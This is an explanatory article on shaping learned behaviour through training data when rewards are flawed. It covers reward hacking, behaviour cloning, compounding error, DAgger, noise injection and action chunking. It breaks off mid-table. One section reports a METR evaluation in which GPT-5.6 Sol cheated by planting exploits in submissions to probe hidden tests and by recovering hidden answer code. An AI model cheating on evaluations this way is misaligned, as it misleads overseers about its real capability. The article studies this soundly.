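# Steering learned behaviour through training data when the reward is imperfect

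## What does it mean to steer behaviour through data instead of reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying to increase a numerical score called the reward. The reward stands in for what the designer wants, but designers seldom manage to specify that exactly, and an agent trained on a faulty reward can learn to raise its score while doing the job badly. One remedy is to fix the reward. Another is to leave it alone, or do without it, and shape the agent through the examples it learns from. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches by whether a human expert scores the agent's behaviour or shows the agent how to do the task.

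### A household robot and its reward

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to clean a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. At each moment, the robot's state is its position, its battery charge and which rooms are still dirty. It takes an action, such as driving to the stairs or starting the vacuum. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, in practice usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A trajectory is one run through the house, with every state and action in order.

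The return is the total reward along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that earns one point at each of three successive steps has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose return is high on average, and that average has a simple form:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy π does so, and the sum runs over all state-action pairs. A designer who edits the reward changes R, and therefore which policy scores highest, while one who edits the training data aims to change F, which describes what the trained policy will do.

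The true reward is a score that would rank behaviour exactly as the robot's owner wants. It is usually unavailable, so training uses a proxy reward that matches it only in part. Skalse and colleagues ignore time and discounting in their example and add up points for each clean room. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the designer rewards only the attic, perhaps because it has the only dust sensor. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1. This is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or defeat the designer's purpose.

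A proxy reward can omit something without doing damage. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. But a proxy that includes every room can still fail. Suppose it gives one point per room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3. The attic and bedroom together then score higher than the kitchen alone on the proxy (2 against 1), but lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen were worth 2 to the owner, the same proxy would be harmless. The designer therefore can't tell whether a proxy is harmless by inspecting it alone, because that also depends on values that nobody wrote down.

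Measuring success is also difficult. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. Completing the washing motions does not establish that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs a separate test. A reward for completing the motions would be easy to compute, but the robot would receive it even if the cup was still dirty.

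### A language model and its scorer

The same gap between a score and its purpose appears in tests of language models. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a task an AI agent can handle. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In January, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack.

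Five months later, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the revised set and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the concealed tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

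The estimate of how long a task the model can handle depends on how METR treats cheating. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

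This test used a finished model, so it cannot show which part of training produced the habit. METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. The test does show that a high score can mean little once the agent has found a way around the task. Developers face the same difficulty in training, where reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards is now a standard way to fine-tune language models (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

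### What each kind of training needs

A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour to copy. A person might steer the cleaning robot through the house with a joystick while a computer logs each state and the action the person chose. Santana notes that the demonstrator can also be a scripted controller or a previously trained policy. Imitation learning is learning a policy from such records without a reward.

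The simplest way to steer behaviour through data is behaviour cloning (BC), which trains the network to give high probability to the action the demonstrator took in each state in the log. It assumes that the demonstrator acted well. If the person with the joystick always skipped the corner behind the bed, the robot learns to skip it too. Small copying mistakes can also lead the robot into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones, a problem called compounding error.

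Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the demonstrations are example responses or transcripts of an agent doing tasks.

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed log, but it uses rewards. The log can come from several people or programs of uneven skill, and the learner tries to work out which of the recorded actions led to high returns, without new trials to check its conclusions. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the score and adjusts. Gao and colleagues note that a physical robot's attempts use up time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and that a failure may break something or leave the robot stuck. Live trials also let an agent find ways of scoring that nobody demonstrated, including both good solutions and hacks.

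| Method | Demonstrator | Recorded data | Reward | Live trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes, a competent one | States and actions | No | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, a person or another model | Prompts and responses, or transcripts | No | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Not necessarily an expert | States, actions and outcomes | Yes | No |
| Online reinforcement learning | No | None required | Yes | Yes |

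Developers often combine these, for instance by cloning demonstrations first and then running online reinforcement learning from the policy that results.

### Two meanings of coverage

Whether a log is good enough depends on what it contains. Researchers call this coverage, a term with two main senses that are easy to confuse.

In the first sense, coverage means breadth, or how many different situations and actions the data includes. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) measures this by counting distinct state-action pairs. The paper studies factory scheduling, where a program decides which machine does which job next. In its experiments, training on logs of random decisions worked better than training on logs from better schedulers. Breadth was the only measured property of the data that correlated significantly with the learner's performance. The paper attributes this partly to a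 reward that arrives often and matches the real objective. That condition matters because a learner with a wrong reward could use the same variety to find better ways of earning that reward.

In the second sense coverage is a ratio. For each state-action pair, divide the share of steps that the desired policy would spend on it by the share of the data that shows it. The largest of these ratios describes the whole log. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built their analysis around this quantity, which they write as C*. Suppose the cleaning robot has a log of 1,000 steps:

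| State and action | Share under desired policy | Share of log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, drive to next room | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Bedroom, vacuum | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Kitchen, wipe counter | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Attic, stand idle | 0% | 20% | 0 |

The log's ratio is 4. It comes from the kitchen, where the desired policy would have produced 400 steps of wiping and the log has 100. The largest ratio can never be below 1, because both columns of shares add up to 100%. If the log contained no wiping, the ratio would be infinite. Chen and colleagues point out that when the ratio is close to 1, the log is nearly expert data and simple imitation may be enough.

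Rashidinejad and colleagues make that last point exact for a problem with a single state, where C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the log. If the best action fills 80% of the log, C* is 1.25. When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the log, and a learner that copies the most common action has a probability of error that shrinks exponentially as data accumulates. Above 2, this method can fail completely, and the learner must use the rewards. A pessimistic learner, which uses the rewards but assigns low value to actions the data barely covers, still succeeds, but the number of records its guarantee requires grows in proportion to C*.

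A log can gain breadth while its ratio gets worse. Adding 1,000 steps of random wandering, none involving the kitchen counter, gives the robot's log more distinct situations but reduces wiping to 5% of the log and raises the ratio to 8. An offline learner with sound rewards may lose little, since the 100 useful records are still there, but a behaviour-cloning robot will learn to wander. A log can also have a good ratio but little breadth. Flawless recordings from one house can have a ratio of 1 for that house and contain no record of a staircase that turns the other way. Gao and colleagues warn that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's own body changes.

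Breadth can be counted, but the ratio depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends rough substitutes. For language models, Block (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, uses a closely related measure, which is how much probability a model places on high-quality responses after its initial training on large amounts of text. Later training can learn little from a good response that the model almost never produces.

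### What the designer can change

The designer of the cleaning robot controls which situations go into the log, including how many houses it covers, which starting points it uses, and how dirty the kitchen is. The designer separately chooses which actions to show in those situations. If two people clean the same kitchen but only one moves the chairs, the robot will learn something different from each of them.

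The designer can also alter records after they are collected. Deleting the 200 steps of idling in the attic raises the kitchen's share from 10% to 12.5% and lowers the ratio from 4 to 3.2, but it leaves the robot with no example of what to do in the attic. Relabelling keeps the situation and replaces the action, so the record of the robot standing in the attic now shows it driving to the kitchen.

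Finally, methods differ in how strongly training holds the learner to the data. Behaviour cloning ignores reward, unrestricted reinforcement learning optimises only reward, and many methods sit in between by penalising departure from a base policy learned from demonstrations. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm for one-state problems has a single setting that moves it from picking the most common action in the log to picking the action with the highest average recorded reward.

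Choices like these can affect whether a faulty reward does harm, as with the robot whose reward counts only the attic. Suppose the data, and a strong enough constraint to stay close to it, leave the robot two possible policies: clean the bedroom and kitchen, or clean all three rooms. The proxy reward scores them 0 and 1, and the owner scores them 2 and 3. Both rank the second policy higher, so the faulty reward does no harm. Adding recordings of a robot that cleaned only the attic would introduce a disagreement, because the proxy ranks that behaviour above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner ranks it below.

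Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. But for any finite set of policies, there is some pair of meaningfully different rewards that never conflict. Restricting what an agent may do can therefore make a wrong reward safe, though the designer's own proxy is not guaranteed to be one of the safe ones. Somebody must also know good behaviour well enough to choose the data, and the agent must keep to that behaviour once training starts to reward departures from it. The central question is when the choice of situations, actions, corrections and restraint can meet these conditions and make up for a reward that remains wrong.

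## Why does a copied policy drift away from its demonstrations?

Compounding error starts with a small mistake that takes a copied policy outside its demonstrations. Suppose the cleaning robot turns too early at the bedroom door and gets stuck on the frame. The person with the joystick never did that, so the log has no examples of a robot stuck in a doorway, and the network has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates badly, the robot moves even further from the situations in the log.

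Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced this drift to an assumption that behaviour cloning borrows from ordinary supervised learning, that test inputs come from the same source as training inputs and don't depend on the model's earlier outputs. This holds for a network that labels photographs, but a policy's actions affect which states it sees next. Its error rate on the demonstrator's states can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on the states it reaches alone.

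### One wrong action in a hundred

Suppose the cleaning task takes 100 steps, and at each step the robot has a 1% chance of choosing an action the demonstrator would not have chosen. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The number of steps an error wastes depends on whether the robot can recover from it. Suppose first that it never can, perhaps because it falls down the stairs, so every step from then on is wasted. The chance that it has fallen by step 10 is about 10%, and by step 100 it is 63%. Adding up these chances over all 100 steps gives an average of about 37 wasted steps. (The match with the 37% above is a coincidence.) Now suppose the robot makes errors at the same rate but corrects each one at once. A step is then wasted only if its own action was wrong, so the average loss is 100 × 1%, or one step.

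Researchers call the number of steps the horizon, H. Write ε for the chance of an error at each step. By step t the robot has had t chances to go wrong, so the probability that it has already done so is at most tε. Summing ε + 2ε + ... + Hε gives εH(H + 1)/2, which is roughly half of εH². This is the quadratic growth in Ross and Bagnell's bound for behaviour cloning. If the robot corrects each error at once, every step contributes only ε and the total is εH, which grows linearly. With an error rate of 0.1%, the average losses are:

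| Steps in the task | Wasted steps, no recovery | Wasted steps, instant recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

If the robot cannot recover from an error, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. The quadratic formula overestimates the loss when errors are common, because it counts further falls down the stairs after the first, when the robot can fall only once. With a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, the formula gives 50.5 wasted steps, but the actual average is 37.

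Loss can still grow linearly when recovery takes several steps. If the robot needs at most five steps to repair a mistake, the loss is at most about 5εH. But the robot also has to know how to make the repair. ε is measured on the states the demonstrator visits, and a flawless demonstrator never shows a repair, so the error rate may be far higher once the robot is off the path. A robot trained by behaviour cloning can then fail for the rest of the task, even in a house where a competent driver could recover from any position. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds and gradually passing control from the expert to the learner. In DAgger, a later method, the expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches.

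### When a longer task is no harder to copy

The calculation above keeps the error rate fixed as the task gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from. Theoretical work published in 2024 accounted for this and found that the guarantee for behaviour cloning need not worsen with task length, provided that training uses a measure of error called log loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses this result and where it stops applying.

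Supervised fine-tuning of language models normally uses log loss, which penalises the policy at each recorded step by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the penalties along a trajectory add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose the demonstrator's entire sequence of actions. Training step by step on log loss therefore also fits whole trajectories.

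A small example shows why the length of a run need not matter. Suppose the learner picks from a million deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same state, and one of them is the demonstrator's own. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator at some point in 5% of runs has a probability of 0.95 to the power of 500, about 7 in a trillion, of matching 500 independent demonstrations. Even if nearly all of the million candidates were this bad, the chance that any of them would match every demonstration is below 1 in 100,000. The calculation is the same whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

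For policies that give each action a probability, the argument uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each possible trajectory has one probability under the demonstrator and another under the learner. The square root of their product, summed over all trajectories, gives the overlap, which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no trajectory in common. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the overlap. If the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates, minimising log loss makes this distance small. How small depends on the number of demonstrations and candidates, but not separately on the horizon.

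The last step is to show that a small distance implies a small loss. Suppose every run starts in the same state and each action always has the same result, so that a deterministic demonstrator always produces the same trajectory. If the learner reproduces this trajectory with probability p, the overlap is √p and the squared distance is 1 − √p. The learner departs from the trajectory somewhere with probability 1 − p, which is at most twice the squared distance. At worst, a departure loses the whole value of the task, so the average loss is at most that value times the probability of a departure. This bound needs no assumption about whether the learner can recover, because it treats every departure as a complete failure.

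The earlier example fits this result if the error rate falls as the task gets longer. With the same number of demonstrations, doubling the task to 200 steps also doubles the number of recorded decisions. If the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.5% as a result, the chance of a perfect run is still about 37%.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions. The learner's set of candidate policies must contain the demonstrator's policy. The same rule must apply at every step, because if each step needed its own rule, a longer task would give the learner more to learn. The total reward for a run must also stay within a fixed range. If each step earns one point instead, a failed run of 200 steps can lose twice as much reward as one of 100, and the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, though still not quadratically.

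The strongest version also requires a deterministic demonstrator. If the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same state, the average loss depends on the Hellinger distance rather than its square. Halving the bound then takes about four times as many demonstrations, instead of twice as many. This matters for language models because people rarely answer the same prompt in exactly the same words.

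### When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

Misspecification means that no policy available to the learner behaves as the demonstrator does. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies a common case in robotics. Developers first train an expert in a simulator, where it can access the exact state, including velocities and objects hidden from a camera. They then train a second policy to copy the expert using only the observations a real robot would have. If two states look identical to the second policy but the expert acts differently in them, more data will not let the second policy match the expert in both.

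Song and colleagues measured how copying error changed with the horizon in three simulated walking and running tasks, for a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and rescaled rewards so that each run's total lay between 0 and 1. The learner received its three most recent observations. Behaviour cloning did markedly worse as the horizon grew. The horizon affected DAgger less, probably because DAgger can learn to recover from mistakes.

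Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with a learner that could represent its demonstrator, showed little dependence on the horizon. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of data. That inference rests on a comparison between two separate sets of experiments, so it is weaker than a test that changed only what the learner could observe.

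Their theoretical analysis shows how misspecification can keep the error rate from falling. Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor reports the wrong room on 1% of steps, and the right action is different in every room. The robot moves to a random room after each step, so earlier readings don't help it work out where it is now. It will choose the wrong action on about 1% of steps and depart from the expert in about 63% of 100-step runs. The first example had the same figures, but here a million more demonstrations would not improve them. Song and colleagues prove that in environments like this the gap between the expert and the best available learner grows in proportion to the horizon until it reaches its maximum, no matter how many past observations the learner remembers.

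They acknowledge that such complete reshuffling is unrealistic. If each state and action instead determine the next state exactly, the robot can combine several readings to work out where it is. The gap for an ideal learner that uses its whole history then stays roughly proportional to the sensor's error rate, whatever the horizon. If the learner's memory is limited, the bound on the gap has a second part that grows with the horizon. For a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time, each additional remembered observation cuts that part to about 28% of its previous size.

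Human demonstrators can cause misspecification too. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The policies predicted a person's action more accurately from an older observation than from the current one, and most accurately from an observation ten steps earlier. If people had responded only to what they saw at that moment, the current observation should have been at least as useful. A policy that receives only the current observation therefore can't fully reproduce how these people acted. Action chunking, where a policy predicts several actions from one observation, helps partly because it allows for the delay between what people see and how they respond.

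The designer can reduce misspecification by choosing a demonstrator that the learner can copy more easily. Song and colleagues trained several simulated experts with different amounts of random motor noise, then copied each of them in an environment with a fixed amount. Some experts trained with more noise were easier for the learner to predict than the expert trained with exactly that amount, and their copies earned more reward. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the environment had no motor noise.

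### When small deviations grow

So far, an action has counted as a mistake unless it matched the demonstrator's exactly. This works for words or chess moves, but a steering angle can be wrong by any amount and will almost never match exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a learner that estimates a curve from exact samples. With n samples, it can reduce its error to about 1/n and still be slightly wrong at almost every point, so the strict count of mistakes stays high however many samples it has. The log-loss guarantee depends on making that count small, so it gives no useful assurance here.

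With continuous actions, drift depends mainly on whether small deviations grow or shrink. If a robot starts one millimetre off its path and the deviation grows by 10% per step, it will be about 12 centimetres off after 50 steps and about 14 metres off after 100. More accurate copying helps little, because halving the initial deviation only delays reaching the same distance by about seven steps.

If deviations instead shrink by 10% per step, the robot can make a new one-millimetre error at every step and never be more than a centimetre off. Engineers call a system stable when disturbances die out like this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes stability as the continuous counterpart of being able to recover from mistakes.

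Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying can be unsafe even in a stable system with an expert who keeps it stable. They construct a family of tasks in which disturbances die out quickly, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. A learner can match the expert closely on the demonstrated states, but the result concerns its error in use when its policy is simple. A simple policy depends only on the current state, responds smoothly to changes in it, and adds either no randomness or the same kind everywhere. For any learning method that returns such a policy, there is at least one task in the family where the error in use exceeds the achievable copying error by a factor of about 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

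The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning. It holds even if the method is given the exact rule used to score its performance. So adding a correct reward to the demonstrations would not prevent the drift in these tasks.

#### Two systems that look the same

The proof depends on two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has one direction in which the expert's recordings show movement and another, hidden direction in which the expert never deviates. Once the learner copies the expert in the visible direction, it still has to decide how to respond to a deviation in the hidden one. Let a be the size of its correction for each unit of deviation. For one choice of numbers in the construction, the deviation changes at every step as follows:

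- In the first system, it is multiplied by 1.4 + a.
- In the second system, it is multiplied by −0.9 + a.

The deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to be below −0.4 in the first system and above −0.1 in the second, so no value works for both. The best compromise is −0.25, which gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15, so the deviation grows by 15% per step in either system.

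Both systems would settle if the learner did nothing. In the first system, however, copying the expert in the visible direction removes an interaction that was keeping the hidden direction under control. The full construction also ensures that the learner deviates, because some runs begin in a separate region where the expert's actions follow a complicated curve, and the learner's small error in estimating that curve pushes it off course in the hidden direction.

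Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of their difficult system. During training, behaviour cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in actual runs rose, so a developer who checked only the held-out error would have concluded that the policy was improving. Random actions did better than every trained policy, because the system settles by itself unless something consistently pushes it the wrong way. More complex policies did better than standard behaviour cloning, including diffusion policies, which generate an action by refining random noise, and policies with action chunking, which avoided exponential growth in error.

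### When the demonstrations have to change

More complex policies may not be enough when the system is unstable without the expert. A robot balancing on two wheels, for instance, falls over if nobody controls it. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows as 2^H, again up to a ceiling. At that rate, an error of 0.001 becomes 1 after about ten steps. The bound applies to every learning method and every form of policy, including policies that use memory or randomness. However, the theorem requires a system with enough dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

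Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in the hardest case, no change to the learning algorithm can remove the exponential growth if the demonstrations come only from the expert acting normally.

These are worst-case results. They show that a method must fail on some system in the family, and they assume that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. A learner that did know could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Many real robots also avoid the unstable case. Zhang and colleagues note that when a policy chooses target positions for a robot arm, a separate low-level controller moves the arm to each target and makes the combined system stable. The theorems are therefore consistent with behaviour cloning working on many robots.

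They do show that the coverage ratio from the previous section leaves something out. A log of the desired policy's own behaviour has the ideal ratio of 1, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such a log can be insufficient for continuous control. The ratio covers only the states that the desired policy visits, while a policy that drifts must also have learned what to do in the states just beside them.

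Simchowitz and colleagues show that suitable data can remove the exponential growth in error, even when the system is unstable without the expert. They assume that the expert keeps the system stable, that both the expert and the learned policy respond smoothly, and that the copying error is already small. If the recorded states are also spread widely and evenly enough around the expert's usual path, the error bound for ordinary behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. Noise injection can produce this spread by disturbing the expert's actions during recording, so that the log includes corrections.

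In the example with two systems, the learner could identify the system from even one recording that began slightly off course in the hidden direction. The expert would respond with −1.4 times the deviation in the first system and +0.9 times in the second, cancelling the deviation in one step either way.

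## Which demonstrations should be collected, and how varied should they be?

Recovery data shows the learner how a competent operator acts from a slightly wrong position, which flawless demonstrations never show. But a robot that can recover in one kitchen may still fail in another, so the designer also has to decide how to divide a limited number of recordings among places, objects and ways of doing the task.

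### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

DAgger is short for dataset aggregation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, describe it as a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Let this policy control the robot, and log the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the newly labelled states to all the earlier data and train the policy again.
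5. Return to step 2, and stop when further rounds bring no improvement.

The data therefore reflects the learner's errors. If the cleaning robot keeps getting stuck on the bedroom door frame, the next round of data contains many states in which it is stuck there, each labelled with how the expert would get it free.

Step 3 takes the most work. If the robot makes 20 runs of 100 steps in each round, the expert must provide 2,000 labels, or 10,000 over five rounds. This is easy when the expert is a program, but a person has to repeatedly name the right action for a robot they aren't controlling.

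Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) requires less from the expert, who takes over only when a run is going wrong and demonstrates from that point on. Zeng and colleagues used a partly automated version in a simulator. They recorded failed runs, marked by hand the moment in each where the expert should have stepped in, reset the simulator to that moment and collected a correction. They started with 200 demonstrations and added 40 corrections in each of three rounds. They repeated this for only five versions of the policy because the marking took so much work, collecting a total of 600 corrections for each type of demonstrator.

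### Disturbing the expert

Noise injection produces recovery data without waiting for the learner to fail, because a computer adds small random pushes to the expert's actions.

Suppose the cleaning robot is driving along a corridor. Any sideways deviation grows by 20% per step if uncorrected, and the expert steers back by 0.9 times the deviation, so 30% of it remains after each step. In undisturbed recordings, the deviation and the correction are always zero, so the learner cannot infer the 0.9 factor. If a random push moves the robot 5 mm to the left, the expert steers 4.5 mm to the right, and the learner can infer the rule from a few such records.

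The log has to contain the action the expert chose, before the computer added the next push. If that push is 5 mm to the left, the robot moves 0.5 mm to the left, and a record of this movement would teach it to drive further off course. The pushes would average out over many records, but the learner would need that extra data. Zhang and colleagues compared the two ways of recording on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. With large pushes (about 0.4, where actions range from −1 to 1), training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the chosen actions improved performance.

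They also prove a guarantee for this method. It assumes that the expert keeps the system stable and that the system and the policies respond smoothly to small changes. Half of the recordings are undisturbed, and half contain random pushes of size σ. Then, for a task of H steps:

error in use ≤ C × (H / σ²) × copying error

Both errors are sums of squared deviations over a run, and C depends on the system but not on H. Doubling the length of the task doubles the factor between the two errors. With undisturbed recordings alone, that factor can grow exponentially with task length in the worst case. For the same copying error, doubling the size of the pushes cuts the bound to a quarter, as long as the pushes stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the system is.

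Random pushes of a fixed size can replace repeated questions to the expert because the pushes and the learner's mistakes both affect the robot through its actions. Suppose a 1 mm error in the action grows into a 10 mm deviation sideways but only a 0.1 mm deviation in height. The pushes then spread the recorded states widely sideways, where the learner most needs examples of corrections. They spread the states little in height, but the learner's errors hardly grow there either. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't need recorded states that spread evenly in all directions, which the guarantee from Simchowitz and colleagues in the previous section required.

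The undisturbed half of the recordings also helps the learner get the expert's normal path right. Most systems don't respond in exact proportion to a disturbance, so pushes can shift the expert's average path. A learner trained only on disturbed runs may therefore be slightly wrong about the normal path, even if it fits its data well.

On HalfCheetah, large enough fixed pushes to the expert worked about as well as DAgger and DART, and needed only one round of data collection. DART also disturbs the expert, but it adjusts the pushes between rounds to resemble the learner's errors. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, DAgger and DART could do worse than fixed pushes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by DAgger's partly trained policy and to DART's aggressive reshaping of the pushes.

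The experts in these comparisons were trained policies, which respond to a push immediately. People take time to react, so their corrections would probably be less clean. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal pushes in every direction may not suit very dexterous work, and they leave open how much repeated rounds with an expert could still add.

### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking addresses drift without changing the data. The policy might predict 15 actions from one observation, carry out the first 8, discard the other 7 and then take a new observation. During those 8 steps the robot works open-loop, without reacting to what its cameras show. Still, chunked policies beat policies that take a new observation before every action on many robot tasks, and researchers disagree about why.

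Zhang and colleagues explain this by stability. Suppose a robot arm settles by itself, so that a deviation shrinks by 10% per step without correction. But each time the policy observes the arm, its faulty correction makes the deviation 50% larger. If it observes the arm at every step, the deviation grows without limit. If it does so once every five steps, each cycle multiplies the deviation by 1.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.98, and the deviation slowly disappears. A policy that tripled the deviation with every observation would need cycles of at least 12 steps for the deviation to shrink. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for systems that settle by themselves, chunks above a modest length keep the error in use within a constant multiple of the copying error, no matter how long the task is.

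In a simulated task where a robot learned to hang up a tool from 100 recorded runs, executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate, while predicting long sequences mattered much less. On HalfCheetah, which doesn't settle by itself, chunking severely hurt performance.

Lazzati and colleagues question whether the commitment itself matters. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. For example, at each step a delayed policy might carry out the sixth action from the prediction it made five steps earlier. On the 90 tasks of Libero-90, delayed policies succeeded at least as often as chunked ones. The human delay described in the previous section partly explains this result, and predicting from past observations also reduces compounding error.

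In some other settings, delay did not explain all of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy also behaves like several models combined, because it has learned to predict actions from observations with many different delays. When they chose the delay at random during a run, the policy performed as well as chunking in every simulated and real setting they tried.

Zeng and colleagues argue that open-loop execution mainly makes up for a short memory. Their policies received only the two most recent observations, which is common in robotics. In one task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. When a scripted expert chose its actions from the current and previous states alone, the trained policy did best if it took a new observation after every action. Zeng and colleagues then gave the script some human-like habits, including pauses of up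 to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. The policy trained on these demonstrations did best when it executed chunks of intermediate length between observations. Two observations didn't show how long the robot had already paused or how often it had lined up the leg, so the policy sometimes repeated the movement until time ran out.

When policies had a longer memory, they no longer had most of their need to carry out actions in chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human-like habits, policies that received 12 to 20 observations and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy that received two observations carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. The same shift appeared in two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, though with only 20 trials per setting.

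Compounding error still matters when data is scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the simpler script did best with chunks of four actions, but this advantage largely disappeared at 200. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the tool-hanging result reflects a small training set or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. The current evidence suggests that memory is the main factor when there are a few hundred demonstrations or more, and stability when there are fewer.

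With HG-DAgger, the policy learned to fix missed insertions but still lined up the leg endlessly, because the corrections came from an expert with the same habits. A team whose policy has a short memory should therefore ask demonstrators to avoid unexplained pauses and repeated adjustments, since more recordings of them won't resolve the ambiguity.

### More places or more recordings?

Recovery data doesn't prepare a robot for a different kitchen. To find out what does, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 tests on a real robot for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They mostly studied two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each stage of a task, and the scores were rescaled so that 1 was perfect.

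In a single environment, training on eight objects gave a score above 0.8 on objects the robot had never seen, and training on 32 gave more than 0.9. Generalising to new environments was harder, and each added environment at first improved the score less than each added object had. When both varied together, the gap between the score and 1 fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of the number of environment-object pairs shrank the gap by about the same proportion.

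Lin and colleagues predict from this pattern that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. They measured a score of about 0.93 with 32 pairs, so the prediction implies that halving the gap to a score of 1 takes almost four times as many pairs. They did not test the prediction, which extends a line through six data points far beyond the largest of them.

Recording more demonstrations in the same places stopped helping after 50 per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Adding objects to each environment helped when there were few environments, but made a negligible difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many environments as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

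They then applied this recipe to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. In eight unseen environments with unseen objects, success rates were:

| Task | Success rate | Standard deviation across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
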